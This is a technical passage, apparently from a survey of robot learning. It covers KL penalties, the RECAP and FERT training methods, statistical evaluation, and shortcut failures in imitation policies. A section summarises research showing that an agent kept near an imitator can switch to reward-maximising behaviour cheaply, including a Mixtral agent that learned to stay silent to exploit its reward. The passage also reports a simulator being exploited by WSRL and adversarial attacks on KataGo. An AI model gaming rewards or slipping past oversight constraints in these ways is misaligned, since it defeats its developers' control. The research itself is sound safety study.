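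An action with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its advantage, since zero times any number is zero. A neural network rarely gives exactly zero, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. With the same advantage and β = 0.1, an action with a reference probability of one in a million rises to only 2%, and the agent would have to try the action first to learn that it is good. This is a reason to use a cloning method that keeps some variety in the policy.

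The penalty is most useful when the reward omits things the demonstrators were careful about. On a simulated door-opening task, Dodeja and colleagues found that WSRL, a method without such a penalty, reached 100% success by exploiting the simulator with movements no real robot could make. Q2RL, which adds an imitation loss for much the same purpose as the penalty, reached 87% with realistic movements. The team notes that this loss sometimes prevents perfect success. The robot policy π*0.6 uses the advantage differently, as an input.

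### Whether staying close to a clone keeps an agent safe

Developers of language models use the same penalty, partly in the hope that an agent close to a model of human behaviour won't do anything people wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the agent still might, because the penalty measures its distance from that model rather than from human behaviour itself.

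Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 5% because its training data is too limited to rule the action out. The imitator is still a good copy, with a divergence of only 0.05 from the people's behaviour. An agent that also takes the action 5% of the time incurs no penalty for departing from the imitator, even though people never take that action.

A careful imitator must leave such possibilities open in unfamiliar situations, and Cohen and colleagues prove that a capable agent can exploit them. Their ideal imitator considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. One program behaves as people do, and another behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then maximises reward. Both fit all past data equally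 well. If the second is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can therefore switch to maximising reward for a total penalty of at most about 14 *nats* (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), however long it continues.

More demonstrations help surprisingly little. They make the simplest unprecedented event harder to describe, which raises the penalty for switching, but the proof shows that this penalty grows extremely slowly.

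The conclusion holds only if the reward is flawed enough that nearly maximizing it does harm, the agent is capable enough to find the harmful strategy, and the limit on its total divergence is loose enough to allow the switch. The proof also uses an ideal imitator that no computer can run. Real neural networks might leave different possibilities open, so the proof alone doesn't establish that today's agents behave this way.

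Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher, Mixtral also played the student, and the agent received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The team first tried a fixed penalty per word fragment, but the agent either learned nothing or ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy. They then gave it a budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the budget, but Mixtral itself then predicted more silence, so continuing used little more. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

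A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to let an agent always do something the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The team thinks it implausible that even so small a share of real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations, even though the same budget allowed less divergence per word, so developers should monitor total divergence.

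The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't test the claim that the penalty for reward-maximising behaviour is small because such behaviour is simple to describe, since silence would be simple to describe under any reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this.

They propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and the penalty rules it out. The leftover probability is the chance that the imitator asks a human for help. As long as the set contains the true model of the demonstrators, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the demonstrators.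 At the time, nobody knew how to compute the imitator efficiently.

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader said the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge results well beyond what they can demonstrate. They might, for example, reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken. These are reasons not to rely on imitation for safety, even cautious imitation, but they do not resolve the flaw in the penalty. Cohen and colleagues also accept that their remedy could limit superhuman performance.

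Other work shows that the danger depends heavily on errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that relaxing the penalty can make an agent more useful if very large errors are rare enough. If large errors are more common, some policies can earn enormous reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. In the learned rewards they measured, large errors appeared to be rare enough. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a language model trained with a deliberately cautious reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, but needed the penalty when trained with an ordinary learned reward. Improving the reward may therefore help more than tightening the penalty.

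Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the requirement that the agent resemble people. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that a very large loss is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, an unfamiliar plan with a 2% chance of losing 100 has an expected loss of 2, which is more than the plan could gain. When the agent's best plan looks bad enough, a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, and that its own choices never trigger a simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it. No computer can run this agent exactly, either. A robotics team still needs force limits and someone who can stop the robot, especially in unfamiliar situations, where a KL penalty protects least.

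## Two robot systems followed from first demonstration to final test

Two recent projects trained real robots using the whole sequence of demonstrations, human corrections and practice. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a policy, π*0.6, to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes, and published the results in November 2025. In October 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and two companies, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, reported on a fleet of up to 96 robots that learned from one another's attempts. Both teams started with vision-language-action models and had people judge whether each attempt succeeded.

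### How RECAP labels actions

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call their training method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π*0.6* (2025), illustrates the problem RECAP addresses with an espresso machine. If the robot picks up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at a bad angle, it will struggle to lock it into the machine. RECAP uses a value function to find mistakes like this bad grasp, which cause failures later in the task.

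The reward at each step is

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt,
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant,
- −1 at every other step.

In a successful attempt, the return from any moment is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. The value function learns to predict this number from the camera images and the instruction, and learns to give very low values to situations that usually end in failure. To judge an action, RECAP compares two predictions made 50 steps, or one second, apart:

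advantage = rewards during the 50 steps + V(afterwards) − V(before).

Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 more steps. If it predicts 2,950 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 2,950 + 3,000 = 0, so the robot is working at the expected pace. If it predicts 2,900, the advantage is +50. If the robot has crumpled a folded shirt and the prediction rises to 3,600, the advantage is −650.

RECAP then adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input for every action above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. The threshold depends on the task. In later training, about 40% of the robot's own actions usually count as positive, but Amin and colleagues lowered this to about 10% for T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. The policy trains on all the data to predict the action from the images, the instruction and the label.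 When the robot performs a task, the label is always "positive".

By Bayes' rule, the policy then chooses an action with probability

π(a | positive) = π(a) × p(positive | a) / p(positive),

where π(a) is how often the action occurs in the data. Suppose the robot has grasped the portafilter squarely in 20% of attempts and at an angle in 80%, and that 90% of the square grasps and 15% of the angled ones have positive labels. Overall, 30% of grasps are positive, so the probability of a square grasp rises to 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 60%. The next round of attempts will contain more square grasps, and the policy can improve again. As with a KL penalty, an action that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero.

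Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, which already carry these labels. The team then fine-tunes the policy on demonstrations of one task, all labelled positive. Next, robots attempt the task, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes. RECAP labels every correction positive, whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that the operator's actions are good. Finally, the team retrains the value function and the policy on all the data for the task and starts another round. Each retraining starts from the pretrained networks, which prevents the policy from drifting over several rounds. In the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report that an average round takes about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

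### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues gave each task a time limit and collected different amounts of practice data:

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
| Folding 11 types of laundry | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 |
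| Assembling and labelling a box | 600 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

They measured the success rate and the *throughput*, the number of successes per hour. For the varied laundry, they tested only button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. On that task and on espresso, the final policy had more than twice the throughput of the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations and about half its failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

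On T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised success above 90% and the second mainly made the robot faster. Throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds, without any human corrections. On box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and doubled in the second, so a team that stopped after one round would have concluded that practice made the robot slower.

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours, and Physical Intelligence showed it assembling 59 boxes in a chocolate factory and folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. These runs show that the system can work for hours, but they don't replace a measured success rate, because a robot can fail on individual items and continue.

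Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways of learning from the same laundry data. One was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the other was a form of cloning that gives more weight to high-advantage actions. Both methods had much lower throughput than RECAP. However, they started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so the difference may not come entirely from how each method used the practice data.

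### Removing one fault

The researchers also tested whether practice could remove a specific mistake. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt within 200 seconds and leave the collar centred and facing up. Every attempt began with the shirt lying flat in a position that often led the demonstration-trained policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

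Behavior cloning doesn't discourage this fault if it occurs in the demonstrations. RECAP can reduce it because attempts that end with the collar down count as failures. It is less clear whether the robot improved without human help. The main text of the 2025 paper says the result was learned without intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for this test alongside about 1,000 unaided ones. The test also used only one shirt and one starting position, so it doesn't show that the robot would avoid the mistake with other shirts.

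### Learning from a fleet's own successes

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), Chao Yu and colleagues trained two-armed robots to arrange flowers, fold a T-shirt, plug in a phone charger, assemble a stool, and pack a phone with its accessories. For each task, they cloned a first policy from demonstrations. Operators then supervised robots running the policy and took over when necessary, as in HG-DAgger. Finally, the robots practised without demonstrations or corrections, while people reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

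The team's method for this stage, FERT, clones the successful attempts and never imitates an action from a failed one. Cloning one's own successes is a simple form of reinforcement learning. If J is the probability of success, its gradient with respect to the policy's weights is

∇J = J × (average over successful attempts of Σ ∇ log π(a | o)).

Making the actions in successful attempts more likely therefore raises the success rate, provided that the update is small and the attempts come from the current policy. For example, suppose an attempt succeeds only if the robot makes the right choice at one point, which it does half the time. Every successful attempt contains the right choice, so training the policy to imitate those attempts makes the robot choose correctly more than half the time.

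But most of a successful attempt shows things the robot already does well. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, and the hard part may be the few seconds in which the lid goes on. FERT uses failures to find those seconds:

1. It takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from near the end of a failed attempt. It skips the last third of a second, when the robot may already have failed.
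2. It searches every stored success, from any robot, for the most similar stretch. The successful robot may have moved up to half as fast.
3. It keeps the ten closest stretches and adds one second before and after each.
4. It trains on the actions in these stretches more often.

Each stored action starts with a weight of 0.5 and is selected for training with probability proportional to its weight. After each failure that matches stored actions, FERT multiplies all the weights by 0.88, then adds up to 1 to an action's weight for each matching stretch that contains it. An action that gains the full 1 from one stretch then has a weight of 1.44, compared with 0.44 for an action outside every stretch, so it appears in training about 3.3 times as often. If the next ten such failures match only other actions, its weight falls to 0.40. This keeps training focused on the policy's most recent difficulties.

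On phone packaging with 16 robots, FERT succeeded 86.7% of the time. When the policy trained on all successes equally, without the search, its success rate fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. By the gradient argument, the policy should improve even without the search, but that argument covers one small update on fresh attempts. Here the policy trained for hours on stored attempts, many from its earlier versions. When the search was used without the extra second on each side, the success rate was 57.5%.

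### Results on five tasks

Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times per task. The table also shows the results of people controlling the same type of robot remotely:

| Task | Demonstrations | After interventions | After FERT | Robots used for FERT | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 | 90.8% |
| T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 | 82.5% |
| Phone charger | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 | 71.7% |
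| Stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 | 83.3% |
| Phone packaging | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 | 75.0% |
| Mean | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | | 80.7% |

Human interventions account for about 45 of the 61 percentage points gained after the demonstrations. FERT then removed about six in seven of the remaining failures. It could barely improve results on the flower task because the policy had already succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts.

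The final policies beat the average operator on every task, but not always the best one. Six operators each made 20 attempts per task. On phone packaging, they succeeded between 5 and 19 times, and without the weakest operator the average would have been 85% instead of 75%. Two operators assembled the stool in all 20 attempts, while the policy succeeded 93.3% of the time. The scoring was also strict. In stool assembly, one missed grasp of a screw counted as a failure, even if the operator could have picked it up on the next try. The operators were also working through a robot, and would probably do much better with their own hands.

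### When small fleets made the policy worse

The researchers fixed the collection time per robot, so a larger fleet produced more data. On phone packaging, FERT reduced the success rate from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots and to 70.8% with eight. With 16 robots it improved on the starting policy, and it kept improving up to 96. On the charger task, the success rate fell from 60.0% to 40.0% with two robots but rose to 90.0% with four. Eight robots were too few for the stool task. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes don't cover enough of the situations where the policy fails.

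The same problem was more severe in intervention training. Training on corrections from a single robot reduced success at stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7%, perhaps because the policy overfitted to one robot and one operator. Larger fleets didn't always help, as success at stool assembly fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with sixteen.

These experiments don't separate the effect of using more robots from the effect of collecting more data. Eight robots working twelve times as long would collect as many attempts as 96, but with less variety between robots. A team with a small fleet could try this, keeping a copy of the starting policy in case practice makes the policy worse.

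During the 96-robot run, which collected 9,834 attempts in a day, a fault stopped at least one robot every 22 minutes on average. The software restarted the affected robots while the others continued, so faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time. If each update had waited for every robot to finish an attempt, the fleet would have collected about a third as many attempts.

### Testing on new robots and objects

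Yu and colleagues tested on two robots that had contributed no training data. Even robots of the same model can differ greatly in calibration and wear. After interventions, the charger policy succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts on one test robot and 31 of 60 on the other. After FERT, it succeeded in 58 and 59, which is good evidence that the policy had not merely adapted to the training robots.

The robots practised folding pink, green and blue T-shirts and were tested on the same three colours. Amin and colleagues tested π*0.6 in the setting where it had practised. That is a fair test for a robot that will stay in one factory, but it doesn't measure how the robot would do elsewhere.

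*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts for a claim about new objects. Lifting five new cups 20 times each gives 100 results, but the evidence about cups in general comes from only five cups. Likewise, Yu and colleagues' evidence about new robots comes from two robots, however often each one is tested.

### Comparing methods fairly

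FERT also did better than RECAP in Yu and colleagues' tests, with a mean success rate of 97.3% against 85.8%. But they ran their own version of RECAP, with a single round of practice, a smaller value network for each task and no pretraining with advantage labels. Both methods started from the same policy. Only RECAP received human corrections, but FERT had far more experience. On phone packaging, FERT's robots made 9,834 new attempts, while RECAP learned from 458 new attempts and 978 recordings from the intervention stage.

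The comparison shows that a large fleet can outperform a small, single round of RECAP without further corrections. It can't show that searching for relevant successes is better than labelling actions, because the amounts of data differ so much. With 458 new attempts, RECAP scored 75.0% on phone packaging, between FERT's results with eight and sixteen robots. The comparison also doesn't show how the full RECAP method, with more than one round of practice, would have done. At box assembly, π*0.6's success rate rose in the second round as well as the first.

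Other teams have matched the conditions more closely. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) gave RECAP two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each and used the same optimiser for every method it compared. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used the same base model, number of training steps and amount of recovery data for both methods, and the scorers did not know which policy they were watching. The paper still cautions that neither method is shown to be better overall, partly because it tested only RECAP's learning from fixed data, without its rounds of practice.

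Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of method. RECAP normally computes its labels from the same attempts that trained the value function, which may have memorised their outcomes. *SimPT* (2026) describes a version with refined labels that inserted a network cable in 24 of 25 test scenarios, compared with 18 for standard RECAP. Both policies were tested from the same starting positions, and the refined version succeeded in every scenario that standard RECAP did. If the two were equally good, all six scenarios where their results differed would favour the same policy only about 3% of the time.

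A comparison should include speed as well as success rate. A robot that succeeds in 95% of three-minute attempts completes 19 tasks an hour, while one that succeeds in 90% of 90-second attempts completes 36. The faster robot is more useful if failures do little harm, but the slower one is more useful if each failure breaks a phone. Amin and colleagues report both measures. Yu and colleagues compare only success rates. Their rules penalise long pauses but set no overall time limit.

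Neither team measured how much the demonstrations contributed, because neither trained a robot without them. On long tasks, training without demonstrations would probably fail. Even after demonstrations, the phone-packing policy succeeded only twice in 120 attempts, and FERT can't learn without successes. The comparison is more informative on shorter tasks. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a robot learning industrial assembly for three hours reached 45% success with demonstrations but no live corrections, and 35% with neither. The robot still had a hand-designed task structure, which may have replaced some of what demonstrations usually provide.

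### Confidence intervals and the number of trials

After training with 96 robots, the phone-packing policy succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts, or 98.3%. The usual approximate 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 96.0% to 100.6%, which is impossible. *Physical AI* recommends the Wilson interval for results this close to 0 or 100%:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

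With p = 0.983, n = 120 and z = 1.96, this is (0.999 ± 0.028) / 1.032, or about 94% to 99.5%. The starting policy succeeded in 95 attempts, an interval of about 71% to 85%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The true failure rate is much less certain. A factory packing 100 phones a day might see anywhere from one failure every two days to six a day.

Small tests can detect only large differences. For a success rate near 50%, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty interval at about 30 percentage points either side after ten attempts and about 10 after 100. To distinguish success rates of 60% and 70% reliably, a team needs about 356 attempts per policy, according to *Physical AI*. A team can reduce this number with a *sequential test*, which is designed for checking results as they arrive and stopping once they are clear. Repeatedly checking an ordinary interval and stopping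 at the first good result would produce too many false positives. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential tests needed up to 70% fewer attempts than tests of a fixed size, and that scoring partial progress distinguished policies sooner than scoring only success or failure.

All these calculations assume independent attempts. If a robot works continuously without anyone resetting the scene, a misplaced box can spoil the next five attempts, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends counting whole runs or correcting for the dependence between attempts. The intervals also describe only one trained policy. Training again on the same data can produce a noticeably different policy. One of Cowling's Diffusion Policy runs, for example, failed every attempt. A claim about a training method therefore needs several training runs as well as many attempts.

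## When the demonstrations cover too little

A policy can fail for reasons that need different fixes, and even a precise success rate doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a robot learned from demonstrations to put a cup under a coffee machine, but it keeps missing the cup. The demonstrations may never have included a cup in that position. The only grip that works there may have been so rare in the recordings that the cloned policy never tries it. Or the cup may always have stood next to a bowl, as in an example from *CIVIL* (2025), so the policy learned to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

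### Telling the faults apart

| Fault | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Situation never shown | The policy succeeds in recorded layouts and fails in new ones | Undo the changes to the scene one at a time until the policy succeeds |
| Action never shown | The policy keeps failing in the same way in a familiar situation, even after practice | Draw many actions from the policy in that situation and look for one that works |
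| Wrong cue | The policy predicts unused recordings well but behaves badly when it is in control | Move the true cue and the suspected false one separately, and see which of them changes the action |

The robot doesn't have to carry out the actions drawn in the second test. A person can demonstrate a grip that works, and the team can check whether any of the draws comes close to it. Too few draws can miss a grip that the policy sometimes chooses. If the policy chooses the working grip 1% of the time, 100 draws have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 draws have a 5% chance.

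A situation missing from the demonstrations is easy to confuse with a policy that relies on the wrong cue, because both cause failures when the scene changes. To tell them apart, the team can move the bowl and leave the cup in place. If the arm follows the bowl, the policy is using the wrong cue. If the arm still finds the cup but fails when the cup is in a far corner, the demonstrations probably didn't cover that corner. Both faults can also come from recordings in which the cup always stood in the same place, since the policy may have learned the place instead of the cup.

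### Tests that move objects, cameras and robots

Many teams test their policies on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks on which the best policies now succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted too slightly for a viewer to notice. A policy that has memorised the movements can therefore score well.

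Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of these tasks at a time. The table shows the success rates of two vision-language-action models:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
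| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |

Some of the changes were large, such as moving the camera to twice its usual distance. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped, because its view of the gripper stays the same when the main camera moves. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time after camera changes. Combining two changes did more harm than their separate effects would predict.

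Newer policies do better in conditions the demonstrations didn't cover, but the improvement varies with the type of change. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on the ordinary LIBERO tasks and 80.03% across the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 88.4% success when the camera is moved, 8.2 points above an earlier method, but a gain of only 0.3 points when the starting pose is changed.

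Changes in starting pose are difficult partly because of how policies describe movement. A gripper to the left of a cup has to move right and one to the right has to move left, so the same intention produces opposite numbers. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes actions in a local frame that depends on what it observes, and it reached 66.0% with changed starting poses. Some failures that seem to come from missing data therefore come from a poor choice of coordinates, which is easier to fix.

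Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further than LIBERO does and found a much steeper fall in success. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4. The arm often went to where the object had been in training.

Faults in the robot's equipment also create situations that demonstrations lack. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies under 22 disturbances, including blocked cameras and late commands. The policies' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. On average, the policies kept a third of their usual success rate when something blocked part of the view, and 39% of it when readings of the gripper's position were noisy. Extra objects on the table reduced success the least.

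### Why experts show few recoveries

Skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their recordings seldom show how to recover from them. If an expert drops a cup in 1% of attempts, 200 demonstrations will contain about two examples of picking it up again. A cloned policy that drops the cup in 20% of attempts needs that skill twenty times as often as the expert did. The shortage of examples gets worse as the demonstrator improves, or if the team discards untidy recordings. This shortage also makes compounding error hard to stop once it begins.

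### Actions the policy never tries

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the results of the actions it tries, so it learns nothing about an action the policy never takes. Suppose a demonstrator uses the better of two grips one time in five, and a certain situation comes up three times in the recordings. There is a 51% chance (0.8³) that the demonstrator never uses the better grip in that situation. In that case, a policy that exactly copies the recorded frequencies gives the better grip a probability of zero, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves it at zero.

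Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (*Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, 2025) prove that having too few demonstrations can block improvement altogether. In some tasks, without enough demonstrations, at least half of all possible sets of recordings produce a clone whose actions can't be recombined into a policy as good as the demonstrator's. No amount of practice with that clone can then reveal what is missing.

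An obvious remedy is to make the policy act at random now and then. But a policy that does so in 5% of steps gets through a 100-step task without a random action in only 0.6% of attempts, and one bad movement can ruin a delicate task. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add variety only where the recordings leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. If the recordings contain a situation n times and action a in n_a of those cases, with A possible actions, they estimate its probability as

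(n_a + 1) / (n + A).

With four possible actions and two recordings that show the same one, this estimate gives 50% to that action and 17% to each of the others. With 96 recordings that all agree, it gives 97% to the recorded action and 1% to each of the others. The final policy mixes a little of this estimate into ordinary cloning. If the estimate has a weight of 10%, each unseen action gets 1.7% in the rare situation and 0.1% in the common one. The extra variety does little harm, because the clone's actions in rare situations were partly guesses anyway. The team proved that the mixture's guarantee on performance before practice is as good as ordinary cloning's, up to a constant factor.

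Robot actions are continuous, so they can't be counted. One method instead trains a group of simple networks on random resamplings of the demonstrations and measures how much the networks' predictions disagree in each situation. It then trains one diffusion policy on the demonstrated actions plus random noise, with more noise where the networks disagree more.

To test the method, they trained policies on 16 simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO. Each policy then made 2,000 practice attempts per task, from which a value function learned to choose the best of several actions that the policy proposed:

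| First policy | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5% | 63.4% |

On three robomimic tasks, the new method beat ordinary cloning by a smaller margin, 2 to 13 percentage points. On a real robot arm, the team used ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot and 100 practice attempts per task. The new method succeeded in 13 of 20 tests with the corn and 16 of 20 at picking up a banana, compared with 5 and 10 for ordinary cloning.

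A further experiment on one robomimic task suggests that the more varied policy helps mainly by giving the value function better actions to choose from, since its practice data was no better than the ordinary clone's. Success was 82.7% when the ordinary clone collected the practice data and the more varied policy proposed the final actions, but 29.4% when the roles were reversed. Dong and colleagues got more varied actions by pooling attempts from several clones instead. Wagenmaker and colleagues' guarantee covers only actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes, so it doesn't ensure finding a technique that no demonstrator uses.

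### When more information makes a policy worse

A policy can have plenty of examples and still learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. As in Yue and colleagues' artificial driving task, a policy that sees the light can predict most of the braking from it. But when the policy is driving, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it may never start braking. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn to watch for pedestrians, and it drives better.

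They also cite a real comparison in which researchers trained the same network to drive in a realistic video game, with and without the car's recent path as an input. The version with the path better predicted the human's driving in recordings not used for training, with an error measure of 0.83 against 0.99 for the version without it. When controlling the car, however, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely. Testing on unused recordings can't reveal the fault because a human was driving in those too, so the false cue still predicted the driver's actions. The cue is often the previous action, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

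De Haan and colleagues address this by training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. During training, they hide a random subset and mark which inputs are missing. With ten inputs, the network contains 1,024 policies, one for each subset. They then look for the subset whose policy earns the most reward in practice, or ask an expert about situations where the policies' actions differ most. The method needs inputs that correspond to separate things, such as the light and the pedestrian, but a camera image isn't divided that way. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to steer a policy towards the relevant part of the image.

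### Shortcuts in large robot policies

Larger datasets have not removed the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three reached for a cola can. The data included both tasks, but each came from a different laboratory's recordings, and the policies had apparently chosen the task based on how the scene looked.

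Such collections invite shortcuts because each laboratory films a few tasks from a few camera positions. Xing and colleagues work out how well the camera position predicts the task when two sets of recordings have no tasks or positions in common. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction), the answer is

4 / (4 + D),

where D adds up the variety of tasks and of camera positions within each set, measured in bits. If each set has one task and one position, D is 0 and the camera gives the task away completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four positions, D is 8 and the score falls to a third.

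The team reproduced the fault on a real robot arm by fine-tuning π0 on one task filmed from one camera and a second task filmed from another. When they swapped the cameras, π0 often ignored the instruction and did the task it had learned from that camera. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised its success rate in these tests from 20% to 75%. But more variety doesn't always help. In simulation, the team increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position, and success on new combinations of task and camera position dropped to zero.

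A policy may also take a shortcut by ignoring its instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of ten tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies they examined tended to fetch the original object. Zhou and colleagues found that a policy still carried out its usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters, and grasped at empty air when they removed the object. OpenVLA-OFT's fairly good score for reworded instructions is therefore weak evidence that it understands language, because rewording would not affect a policy that ignores instructions.

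### Gaps in agents that learn without people

Practice without demonstrations can avoid some of these shortcuts. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained a general language-and-vision model to control a simulated robot, rewarding it only for finishing the task. On new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes, it succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 0.75% for a π0.5 policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. On ordinary LIBERO tasks it reached 74.4%, well below π0.5's 97%. The model also reasons in words before each movement, so training without demonstrations may not explain all of its advantage on new tasks.

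But an agent that practises alone sees only the situations its own behaviour produces. The Go program KataGo learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In 2022, researchers trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until the stones were captured. The adversary was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

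In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its self-play. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary, but a newly trained adversary used a larger ring to beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary beat a December 2023 version with an unrelated trick.

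For the second defence, the team trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo rarely lost to earlier adversaries when it searched enough positions. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% when KataGo searched 65,536. The third defence used a different type of neural network, which lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

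Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only opponents as strong as itself has little reason to explore odd positions. Their experiments show that learning to defend against a known attack is easy but gives little protection against the next one. They don't show whether training on human games would have prevented the weakness.

### Repairs, from cheapest to most expensive

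For missing actions, a team can try posterior behavioural cloning first, since it needs no new recordings. The other repairs are in rough order of cost:

1. Vary the starting conditions. A demonstration takes about as long from an unusual position as from the usual one. Fei and colleagues trained a policy on over 20,000 successful attempts in varied simulated scenes, and its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Vary each thing independently, so that no camera position or background belongs to one task.

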